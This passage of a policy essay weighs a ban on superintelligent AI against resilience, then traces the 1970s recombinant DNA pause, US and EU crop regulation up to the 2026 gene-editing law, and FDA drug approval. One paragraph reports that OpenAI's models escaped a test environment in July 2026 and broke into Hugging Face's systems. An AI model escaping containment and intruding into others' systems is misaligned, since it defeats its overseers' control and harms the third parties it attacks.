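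A reply in the same magazine, Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, makes Sunstein's objection concrete. Advanced AI might help to prevent pandemics, asteroid strikes and runaway climate change, so hampering it could deprive humanity of the tools it needs to survive. This counts as a benefit in the formula and can matter a lot. If B is 100, L is 1,000,000, and AI would prevent other disasters that have a 0.1 percent chance of causing the same loss, the benefit rises to 1,100 and the threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.11 percent. The threshold then stays at about 0.1 percent or above, however large the loss gets. But to outweigh a 10 percent danger from superintelligence, superintelligence would have to prevent other disasters with a combined chance of about 11 percent, all of them disasters that the permitted kinds of AI could not prevent.

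The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against prohibition in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades because organisations are slow to change how they work, even when the technology improves quickly. They doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept, and think people can keep control of capable systems with familiar methods such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs.

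Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote the newsletter article that Tokson attacks, which argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For instance, email providers can filter fraudulent emails that criminals write with AI, no matter who made the model. They object to policies that limit powerful AI to a few companies or states, partly because such limits are hard to enforce and partly because a world that depends on a few controlled systems has fewer ways to recover when one of them fails. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) reaches a related conclusion, that governments should regulate specific applications of large language models instead of writing general rules for all of them.

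In the formula, resilience mainly reduces L. If better defences cut the loss from 10,000 to 1,000, the threshold rises from about 1 percent to 9.1 percent, and a regulator can tolerate much more uncertainty about p. This works for fraud, cyberattacks and other harms that leave people able to respond, but it does much less for extinction, which leaves nobody to recover. A government that permits a technology whose worst case is 10,000 times its benefit is acting as if p were below 0.01 percent, even if it refuses to estimate p.

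The disagreement between supporters of prohibition and supporters of resilience depends mainly on whether the first serious loss of control would be survivable. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A supporter of prohibition can take this as a sign that the risk is higher than people thought. A supporter of resilience can answer that the victim noticed the attack and is still in business. The incident is fairly good evidence that controls fail, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if they failed with a far more capable system.

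Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to reduce the uncertainty, by funding research on AI risks and monitoring how people use AI and how it fails. In the option-value example, that work raises q, the chance of discovering a harm before it is too late. It would also help supporters of a ban, who otherwise have no way of knowing when to lift it.

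## Genetic engineering: a research pause that was relaxed, and crops that Europe and America treated differently

In the 1970s, molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments because nobody knew how dangerous the work was. They resumed under strict rules and studied the danger, and within about eight years the American government had lifted most of the restrictions. Companies later used the same technology to modify crops. American regulators let farmers plant these crops from the mid-1990s, while European governments approved very few. The European Union did not substantially change its approach until 2026.

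### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. By 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues could splice foreign DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and replicate it in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, some scientists feared that a bacterium carrying DNA from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory, settle in people's intestines and give them cancer. No experiment had established whether this could happen.

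Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had given up a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to learn that other scientists were requesting plasmids for similar experiments. The National Academy of Sciences had him lead a committee, which planned an international conference for February 1975. Its members realised that somebody would probably do the experiments that worried them most before then. In July 1974 they published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to hold off voluntarily from giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and from joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids.

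The pause required little sacrifice because it covered a small part of a young field, no company was selling a product yet, and it lasted only about seven months. It had no legal force, but Berg later said that researchers all over the world observed it. Most of them depended on public grants and published their results, so a breach would have been hard to hide for long.

### Matching containment to a guess about the hazard

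About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead, with initially strict safeguards that they would adjust as they learned more. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of risk, each matched with a combination of physical containment (barriers around the organisms) and biological containment (organisms that cannot live outside the laboratory).

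| Assumed risk | Example | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that creates sprays | Existing strains, until safer ones are available |
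| Moderate | Growing DNA from animal viruses or primates in bacteria | Gloves, more use of safety cabinets, air pressure that keeps germs in | Strains that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, filtered or incinerated exhaust air | Rigorously tested strains that researchers can confine to the laboratory |

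The participants still wanted to defer some experiments they considered too dangerous for any existing laboratory. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

Biological containment, which meant using bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, was a clever part of the plan. Scientists could argue for years about whether a bacterium with a virus gene would cause cancer, but the answer mattered much less if the bacterium couldn't survive outside. Safer strains could also justify simpler laboratories. Berg and colleagues insisted that researchers rigorously test a disabled strain before relying on it.

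The risk levels were guesses. For example, the participants ranked DNA from primates as riskier than DNA from frogs because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that infect humans. This was plausible but untested. Berg and colleagues admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and called them interim assignments. They also pointed out that molecular biologists do not usually study how bacteria survive in nature and would need help from people who do.

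The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using K-12, the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2, researchers had to disable the strain so that no more than one in 100 million cells would preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 also required tests in animals and people to confirm that limit.

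The government's notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, acknowledged that these rules were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. Cloning random pieces of primate DNA now required either the most secure kind of laboratory with an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain. NIH also banned the deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) reports that a national advisory committee oversaw the system together with committees at each institution. But the guidelines bound only research that NIH conducted or funded. NIH expected other laboratories to adopt them (NIH, 1976) but could not force drug companies to do so.

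### Testing the fears and loosening the rules

Researchers first tested whether K-12 could live in people. In British experiments published in 1975, volunteers swallowed large numbers of the bacteria, which mostly disappeared from their guts within days. Specialists in infectious disease reviewed this kind of evidence at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to stick to the gut, resist the body's defences and spread to other people, and K-12 had lost several of the traits this requires. The meeting's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported to NIH that inserting foreign DNA would not enable K-12 to cause an epidemic.

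Basic research that year provided further reassurance. Biologists found that stretches of unused DNA interrupt most animal genes. Animal cells cut these stretches out of the working copy of a gene, but bacteria cannot, so a bacterium that picked up a random piece of human DNA would rarely be able to make the human protein.

The most direct test was of the tumour-virus scenario. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH chose polyoma, which infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in rodents. In a maximum-security laboratory, they put its DNA into disabled *E. coli*, then fed the live bacteria to mice or injected them. None of the mice became infected. In related tests, they injected mice with a bacterial virus carrying two joined copies of the polyoma DNA. This did cause infections, but far less readily than polyoma itself. The team published these results in 1979.

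This is good evidence against the fear that started the pause, because the team used a sensitive test and tried to cause the infection. It is weaker evidence about other viruses and about hosts hardier than K-12. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in 1979 that the experiments had not assessed all the risks. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists had overstated the agreement at Falmouth, where some participants worried that plasmids could pass from K-12 to hardier bacteria.

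NIH loosened the rules in stages. In December 1978 it exempted several classes of experiment and lowered the required containment for many others. In January 1980 it moved most work with E. coli K-12 to the lowest level of physical containment, and in 1982 it replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case review. That year it also considered making the guidelines voluntary, but kept them compulsory for the researchers it funded.

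The rules hindered some research while they were in force. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took his team to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to clone the human insulin gene, because he had no suitable maximum-security laboratory at home. The attempt failed when rat DNA contaminated the samples. The company Genentech built the gene from chemicals instead, which let it avoid the strict conditions for human DNA, and its insulin went on sale in the United States in the early 1980s. The rules changed who made the discovery and how, but probably did not delay insulin by much.

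Nobody has shown that the guidelines prevented an illness. Researchers around the world have since done enormous numbers of these experiments under much lighter rules without causing an epidemic, so the original restrictions were probably tighter than they needed to be. That does not make them a mistake, because scientists did not know this in 1975 and found it out fairly quickly.

### What the scientists left out

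Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists at Asilomar had made public policy in private. They had chosen the participants and the questions, and focused on how to keep laboratory accidents from hurting people. The organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. They also said little about commerce, although Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, a few months before NIH issued guidelines that did not bind companies.

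Berg replied that the organisers had only a few days, and that accidents were the part of the problem that scientists had expertise in. A conference that also had to settle the ethics of altering human embryos would probably not have reached agreement on anything. Journalists attended and reported on the debates, and the government later added more members of the public to the NIH advisory committee. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments until a panel of residents had examined them. The panel let the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, which suggests that outsiders could handle the technical questions reasonably well.

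The reply is convincing on accidents and much less so on misuse. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began a large secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, whose scientists used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. Safety cabinets and disabled bacteria would not have stopped it. Misuse was a serious danger, but the scientists' success in guarding against accidents made it easy to think that they had dealt with the technology's dangers in general. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg warned that in later cases scientists in public institutions should act early, because it would be too late once company researchers dominated a field.

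### The same crop under two triggers

The NIH guidelines were written for laboratory research. They still had no specific containment conditions for whole plants and animals in June 1986, when the US Department of Agriculture first proposed research guidelines for modified farm species (Federal Register, 1994).

The White House published its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology the same month. Officials decided that existing laws were enough, and that agencies should regulate a product according to its traits and intended use, regardless of how it was made. The Department of Agriculture would assess risks to other plants, the Environmental Protection Agency would oversee pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration would oversee food safety. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would generally treat food from modified plants like other food. It encouraged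 companies to consult it before selling a new variety, but did not require them to.

European lawmakers based regulation on the breeding method in a 1990 directive, which Directive 2001/18 replaced in 2001. The law defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or natural recombination. Anyone who wants to release a GMO must first submit a risk assessment and get approval, which lasts at most ten years. The law exempts older methods with a long safety record, such as using radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations.

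The two triggers can lead to opposite results for plants that behave identically. Suppose three breeders each make a crop that tolerates the same weedkiller. One exposes seeds to a chemical and selects a tolerant mutant, another inserts a gene from a bacterium, and a third edits one of the plant's own genes. If farmers spray too much, resistant weeds can spread in all three fields. Under the European directive, the breeder who used the chemical needs no GMO approval, while the one who inserted a gene does. Until 2018, it was unclear whether the breeder who edited a gene needed approval.

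American practice never fully matched the principle. The Department of Agriculture's rules applied mainly to plants made with DNA from plant pests, which at first covered most modified crops because researchers used a plant-infecting bacterium to carry genes into them. In 2016 the department decided that it did not need to review a mushroom edited to resist browning, because it contained no such DNA, so the decision depended on how the mushroom was made. Canada comes closer to basing review only on the product, since its regulators assess any plant with a novel trait, including conventionally bred ones.

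A method is usually easier to identify than a dangerous trait, which is part of the appeal of using computing power as a trigger for AI rules. A rule based on a method also covers hazards nobody has thought of yet. But the method is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less reliable as people find other ways to get the same result.

The permissive approach in the United States also led to mistakes. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved StarLink, an insect-resistant maize, only for animal feed, because it could not rule out that a protein in it caused allergies. In 2000 campaigners found traces of StarLink in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of food products. Government scientists then tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that the protein was responsible. These remedies removed StarLink from the market, but they were slow and expensive.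 If the protein had been dangerous, they would have been a poor substitute for testing it beforehand.

### Europe's halt in approvals

The first American shipments of genetically modified soybeans reached Europe in 1996. That same year, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating beef from cattle with "mad cow disease". Officials had assured the public for years that beef was safe, and many Europeans were unwilling to trust similar assurances about soybeans.

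The EU approved no genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law ordered a halt. In June 1999 five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing modified food, and they had enough votes to do so. The EU adopted such rules in 2003, and the Commission ended the halt the next year by allowing imports of Bt11, an insect-resistant sweet maize.

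The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay", both by halting approvals generally and in its handling of 24 of 27 individual products. It also found that nine bans by six countries were not based on proper risk assessments. Trade rules allow provisional restrictions when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but the panel rejected that defence because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the products and found no reason for the bans.

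The panel ruled on governments that had an approval procedure and would not complete it. It did not decide whether modified crops are safe, or whether a country may require approval before sale. Refusing to complete the procedure also went against the Commission's 2000 guidelines on precaution, which tie provisional measures to scientific evaluation and review.

The ruling changed very little on farms. National governments kept disagreeing about individual crops, even when the EU's food safety agency had found no safety problem, and in 2015 the EU gave them the right to ban cultivation for reasons other than safety. More than half of the member states used that right. Nearly all commercial planting of modified crops in the EU has been of one insect-resistant maize, MON810, mostly in Spain, but Europe imports large amounts of modified soybeans to feed its livestock. *Lawsuit filed with European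 Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, published by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against modified food, attributes the lack of cultivation to opposition from consumers and the market. That is partly right, so even much faster approval might not have led to many more modified crops in European fields.

### What Europe may have lost

The best-known estimate of the benefits comes from the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), they combined 147 studies of modified soybeans, maize and cotton from around the world. The studies used data from farm surveys or field trials and compared modified crops with conventional ones. The average effects were large, but they differed a lot by trait:

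| Change compared with conventional crops | All modified crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +22% | +25% | +9% |
| Quantity of pesticide | −37% | −42% | No clear change |
| Farmers' profit | +68% | +69% | +64% |

These gains are not a reliable estimate of what Europe gave up. Yields rose by 14 percentage points more in developing countries than in rich ones, where farmers already had effective pesticides. Many of the studies were about insect-resistant cotton, which grows in only a few parts of Europe, and no company was selling modified varieties of wheat, one of Europe's main crops. Farm surveys can also overstate the gains, because the first farmers to adopt a new seed may be more skilled ones who would have had better harvests anyway. Only some of the underlying studies corrected for this.

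National statistics are less encouraging. The US National Academies' review, *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), found no clear sign that modified crops had made American yields of maize, soybeans or cotton grow faster than before. Both findings can be true, because a trait can prevent losses in fields with many pests without changing the long-term national trend. The review also found no good evidence that food from these crops was less safe than conventional food, but it considered herbicide-resistant weeds a major problem in farming.

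So wrongful restriction probably caused Europe real but fairly modest losses from the crops that were available. Nobody can count the crops that European breeders never developed because they did not expect to be able to sell them. The losses may have been greater elsewhere. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European attitudes, aid and trade discouraged African governments from allowing modified crops, although African farmers had more to gain.

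### Gene editing and the regulation of 2026

Gene editing made the European trigger much harder to defend. CRISPR, first described as a gene-editing tool in 2012, lets a breeder change a few letters of a plant's DNA at a chosen place without adding anything from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisms made with mutation techniques developed mainly since 2001 fall under Directive 2001/18. A breeder who made a single chosen mutation with CRISPR therefore needed full approval, even though plants with thousands of random mutations caused by radiation remained exempt.

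The judges were interpreting an exemption that lawmakers had based on a long safety record, which new techniques lacked. Their ruling was still hard to enforce. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) notes that no laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA sequence. An inspector may therefore be unable to tell whether imported seed is legal.

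The regulation, which the two institutions adopted on 17 June 2026, divides plants made with certain new genomic techniques into two categories. Breeders can put a plant into category 1 if its changes could also have come about naturally or through conventional breeding. For targeted mutations, this means that:

- each substitution or insertion is at most 20 DNA letters long, while deletions can have any length;
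- no protein-coding sequence has more than three such changes;
- the plant has at most 20 changes for each copy of its genome, so bread wheat, with six copies, may have three times as many as barley, with two.

Under certain conditions, breeders may also insert longer pieces of DNA from plants they could have crossed with the crop. Once an authority has verified that a plant meets the criteria, the GMO rules no longer apply to it. Every other edited plant goes into category 2 and still needs a risk assessment and approval. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay entirely under the old law.

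The new rules still depend partly on how breeders made a plant, although WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (2026), a news agency report, describes them as a shift from that to the plant's genetic characteristics. A breeder who inserts a bacterial gene still needs approval, however harmless the plant, while a conventional breeder still does not have to show anything. Lawmakers did add a rule based on the plant's traits, which keeps edited plants out of category 1 if breeders intend them to tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide. But they applied it only to plants made with the new techniques, although they acknowledged that herbicide-tolerant crops can cause resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique".

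Some of the older caution remains. Seed sellers must label category 1 seed, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), authorities can take emergency measures if a category 1 plant is likely to pose a serious risk, and member states can restrict or ban growing category 2 plants. The reform leaves out animals and microorganisms because lawmakers know less about them. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, list this omission, the exclusions from category 1 and unresolved patent concerns among the reform's limitations.

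The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission, and until then edited plants remain under the old GMO rules. As of early October 2026, the Commission still has to write the detailed rules on what breeders must submit; its call for evidence on them closed on 28 September. In September, a coalition of plant breeders, farmers and food businesses asked the Court of Justice to strike the regulation down. They argue that lawmakers wrongly assumed category 1 plants to be equivalent to conventional ones and violated the precautionary principle. Gerd Winter, one of the coalition's lawyers, told GMWatch that the high threshold for admitting such a case is a problem.

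England moved faster after Brexit and created its own lighter rules for "precision-bred" plants in 2023. Under a new agreement with the EU, however, the European framework will apply in Great Britain from July 2028, and England's separate rules will end in October 2029, according to HGF Law's *Precision-Bred Plants* (2026).

### Is Europe more cautious in general?

Modified crops are weak evidence for the common claim that Europeans take precautions and Americans take risks, because the case is famous only because the two disagreed. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Jonathan Wiener, Michael Rogers, James Hammitt and Peter Sand, uses a random sample of risks instead. The researchers listed almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment from the literature, randomly selected 100, and judged whether European or American rules were stricter for each one in every year from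 1970 to 2004.

Averaged over all the risks and years, they found no significant difference between European and American strictness. Europe became modestly stricter relative to the United States from about 1990, but for most risks the relative position of the two did not change. In the book's case studies, Europe was more cautious about some risks, such as genetically modified food and hormones in beef, while the United States was more cautious about others, such as fine particles in the air and catching mad cow disease from donated blood.

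Random selection is a major strength of the study because it prevents researchers from picking cases that suit them, but it also gives a minor workplace hazard as much weight as climate change. The study mainly compared written rules, which may differ from what inspectors enforce, and its data end before the EU's major chemicals law of 2006. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel found a much clearer European shift towards strictness after 1990, but he concentrated on prominent disputes. The two accounts are consistent if Europe became stricter mainly about the risks that worried the public most. Knowing that a regulator is European therefore does little to help predict how it will treat a new risk, unless you also know how the public feels about that risk.

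### Why the laboratory rules changed faster

NIH made its first major revision two and a half years after issuing its guidelines. Europe's new rules for edited plants will begin to apply 27 years after the 2001 directive and ten years after the 2018 judgment.

Part of the difference is procedural. The NIH director could change the guidelines himself, on the advice of a committee and after public comment. To change the directive, the Commission had to study the problem, publish a proposal and win the agreement of both the Parliament and a large majority of national governments. It finished the study in 2021 and published the proposal in 2023, and negotiations lasted until December 2025. Any of these institutions could hold up a revision, leaving the existing rule in place.

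The people affected were also in different positions. The biologists under the NIH guidelines could run the experiments that might free them from the rules, and they had a strong incentive to do so quickly. They also sat on the committee that advised on revisions, which sped up the process but gave critics good reason to distrust it. In Europe, seed companies had the most to gain from looser rules, but shoppers saw little benefit in a crop that made weeding cheaper, and organic farmers and food brands had built businesses on avoiding modified ingredients.

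Many objections to modified crops were about who owns seeds, whether organic farms can keep their fields free of modified plants, and whether shoppers can choose what they eat. Safety tests could not answer these objections, whereas the earlier fears about laboratory research had been specific enough for a mouse experiment to weaken them. Lack of evidence does not explain the European delay very well. In 2010 the Commission summarised 25 years of EU-funded research by more than 500 independent groups and concluded that modified organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants.

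Lawmakers have scheduled reviews of the new regulation, but they are years away. The Commission must report between three and seven years after the first decision on a plant, and complete a full evaluation two to three years after that report. If the first decision comes in late 2028, the Commission will finish the evaluation between 2033 and 2038. Changing the law would then require another proposal and round of votes.

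## Medicines: proof of safety and benefit before sale

Under approval regulation, nobody may sell or use a product until an authority has judged the evidence for it. The best-known example is the American system for new medicines, in which a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and that it works before selling it. Congress built this system in stages, mostly after disasters. Economists and doctors have since tried to measure the harm it prevents and the harm it causes, so the evidence on both wrongful permission and wrongful restriction is unusually good for medicines.

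### The sulfanilamide deaths

In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the first federal drug law, passed in 1906, banned false statements about a drug's ingredients but not false claims that the drug worked. Congress then banned false claims made with intent to defraud, so officials had to prove what a seller believed. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history published by the FDA, describes how this rule failed with Banbar, a supposed cure for diabetes that contained milk sugar and horsetail. Some diabetics took it instead of insulin. When the FDA seized Banbar in the 1930s, the seller produced letters from grateful customers, and officials produced death certificates for a number of the letter writers. The court let him go on selling it because he had not meant to deceive anyone.

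In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. The company's chief chemist had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent related to antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and the law did not require it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

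The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to finding the bottles, and together with state and local officials they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the drug only because its label was false, since "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it did not. Ballentine notes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal authority to act.

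The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But a drug was approved by default if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180. The act did not require evidence that a drug worked.

### Thalidomide and proof of benefit

From 1958, Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on the drug industry, which showed that much of the evidence for its drugs was poor. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later recalled that companies would give samples to a doctor, and the doctor would write back that eight patients had all done fine. Kefauver's proposals for stricter rules made little progress until the thalidomide disaster.

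Thalidomide, a sedative that many European women took early in pregnancy, has caused more than 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. An American company applied to sell it in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly told the company that its evidence was inadequate, which kept the 60-day deadline from passing. By late 1961, doctors abroad had discovered the birth defects. The company had meanwhile given samples to American doctors, and about 20,000 patients took the drug, often without knowing it was experimental. Junod reports that more than a dozen affected babies were probably born in the United States.

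In 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which ended approval by default and required companies to get a positive decision from the FDA before selling a new drug. Companies also had to obtain patients' informed consent to experiments and provide "substantial evidence" that a drug had its claimed effect. The standard of proof was not especially high, but the evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies, so letters from satisfied doctors did not qualify.

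The largest change in 1962 concerned effectiveness, even though thalidomide's main failing was that it was unsafe and the 1938 law had already kept it off the American market. The crisis gave Congress a reason to pass a bill that Kefauver had prepared in response to other problems. There was still a good argument for considering effectiveness, because nearly every drug has side effects, and a regulator can't judge whether they are acceptable without knowing how patients benefit.

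The new standard also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938. Thirty expert panels reviewed them, and by 1984 the agency had classed about 1,050 of some 3,440 products as ineffective.

### From the first human test to approval

A company must apply to the FDA before it first gives a new drug to people. It submits results from animal tests, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial, which an ethics board must also approve. The FDA has 30 days to respond and can halt the trial if the risk to volunteers is unreasonable. If it raises no objection in that time, the trial may begin, so this stage still works rather like the 1938 law. FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, describes the trials that follow:

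| Stage | Participants | Usual length | What the company has to find out | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | What dose people tolerate, and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More about safety, and how best to design the final trials | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits a particular group of patients, and its less common side effects | 25–30% |

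Multiplying these rates suggests that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get past Phase 3. If a drug does, the company submits everything it has learned to the FDA, including data from studies abroad. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and usually another 6 to 10 months to judge it. Its specialists check the data, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or missing results. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, the agency may also consult an outside committee before a senior official decides. An approval covers a stated use, and the FDA and the company agree on the instructions for doctors.

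Under the usual standard, a drug with no effect has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a Phase 3 trial by luck. The FDA has traditionally asked for two successful trials, and a drug with no effect would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts. Since 1997 the law has also let the agency accept one trial with supporting evidence, as it often does for cancer and rare diseases.

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000 and 3,000 people take the drug, there is a 74 percent chance that none of them will have it. Companies therefore have to keep reporting problems after approval, and the FDA can withdraw a drug.

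### Who gets blamed

The harm from approving a dangerous drug is easier to see than the harm from delaying a good one. Journalists can find the victims of a dangerous drug, and Congress can ask who approved it. When the FDA approves a good drug two years late, people die in the meantime from a disease it could have treated, and their families may never learn that a treatment existed. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the libertarian Foundation for Economic Education, says that these people lie in an "invisible graveyard". President Kennedy gave the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey a medal for holding up thalidomide, but it is hard to think of a reviewer who became famous for approving a drug quickly.

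In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the agency's power comes largely from its reputation with several audiences, including doctors, scientists, companies, patients and Congress. Officials can end a delay at any time, but they can't reverse an approval without publicly admitting a mistake. An agency that wants to protect its reputation will therefore tend to wait when it is unsure.

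Concern for reputation can also speed up approval. In a 2002 study of several hundred drug reviews, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs sooner when the disease got more press coverage and when wealthier patient groups campaigned on it. Officials apparently respond to the victims of delay once those victims become visible, so people with an obscure disease and no organisation may wait longer.

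### AIDS and accelerated approval

In the mid-1980s most people with AIDS died within a few years of diagnosis, and no approved drug targeted the virus. Many patients thought it absurd for the government to protect them from side effects. The FDA approved the first such drug, AZT, in March 1987, after a trial of 282 patients in which 19 people taking the placebo died, compared with one taking AZT. Activists wanted other drugs approved just as quickly. In October 1988 ACT UP organised a protest of about a thousand people at the agency's headquarters. Some activists taught themselves the science and won seats on the committees that planned trials.

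The FDA gave patients more access to experimental drugs outside trials, and in 1992 it created accelerated approval for serious diseases. This lets a company win approval by showing that a drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. For HIV the endpoint was the number of certain immune cells in the blood, and for cancer it is often whether a tumour shrinks. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. Patients can get the drug years earlier, but they take it before there is good evidence that it helps.

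A drug can improve a surrogate measure and still increase deaths. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to survivors of heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. When researchers compared the drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

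Confirmatory trials have also often failed to show a benefit to patients. In 2024 Ian Liu and colleagues looked at 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, each at least five years old. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 of them. Some of the AIDS activists had seen this problem early. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, an offshoot of ACT UP, asked the FDA not to rush the approval of a new HIV drug before a larger trial could show whether it worked. In 2022 Congress responded to delays in confirmatory trials by letting the FDA require that the trial be under way before it approves the drug.

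### Evidence on the cost of delay

The economist Sam Peltzman made the first serious attempt to measure the cost of the 1962 amendments. About 40 new drugs a year reached the American market before 1962 and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman's statistical model, based on the earlier period, had predicted 41 (figures from *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a page by critics of the agency). He compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones. He estimated the waste from experts' ratings of drugs and from whether demand for new drugs fell as doctors gained experience with them. Peltzman concluded in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the losses greatly exceeded the savings, and that the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

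The count of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, though, so the amendments cannot explain all of the decline. In the count, a minor variation on an old drug also carries the same weight as a major advance. A more basic objection is to the study's assumption that doctors and patients soon notice when a drug doesn't work. Reason, a libertarian magazine that praised the study, expected defenders of the FDA to attack this premise. The defenders had a strong case, since many illnesses improve without treatment and doctors had been prescribing the drugs that the expert panels later found ineffective, in some cases for decades.

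Britain had lighter rules than the United States. Cato Institute's *Rx more regulation or better therapies* reports that new drugs for high blood pressure kept appearing in Britain between 1963 and 1973, while the FDA approved none. High blood pressure causes strokes, so some patients probably died because of the delay. The same article criticizes the United States for being slow to approve drugs for irregular heartbeats, but drugs of this type later killed patients in the trial of encainide and flecainide. Faster approval would have helped patients with high blood pressure but might have harmed those with irregular heartbeats.

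Some delay came from a shortage of reviewers at the FDA, not from its standards of proof. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for deadlines. A typical review took about two years around 1990 and little more than one by the end of the decade. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that the agency later withdrew for safety reasons at 56,000 years at most.

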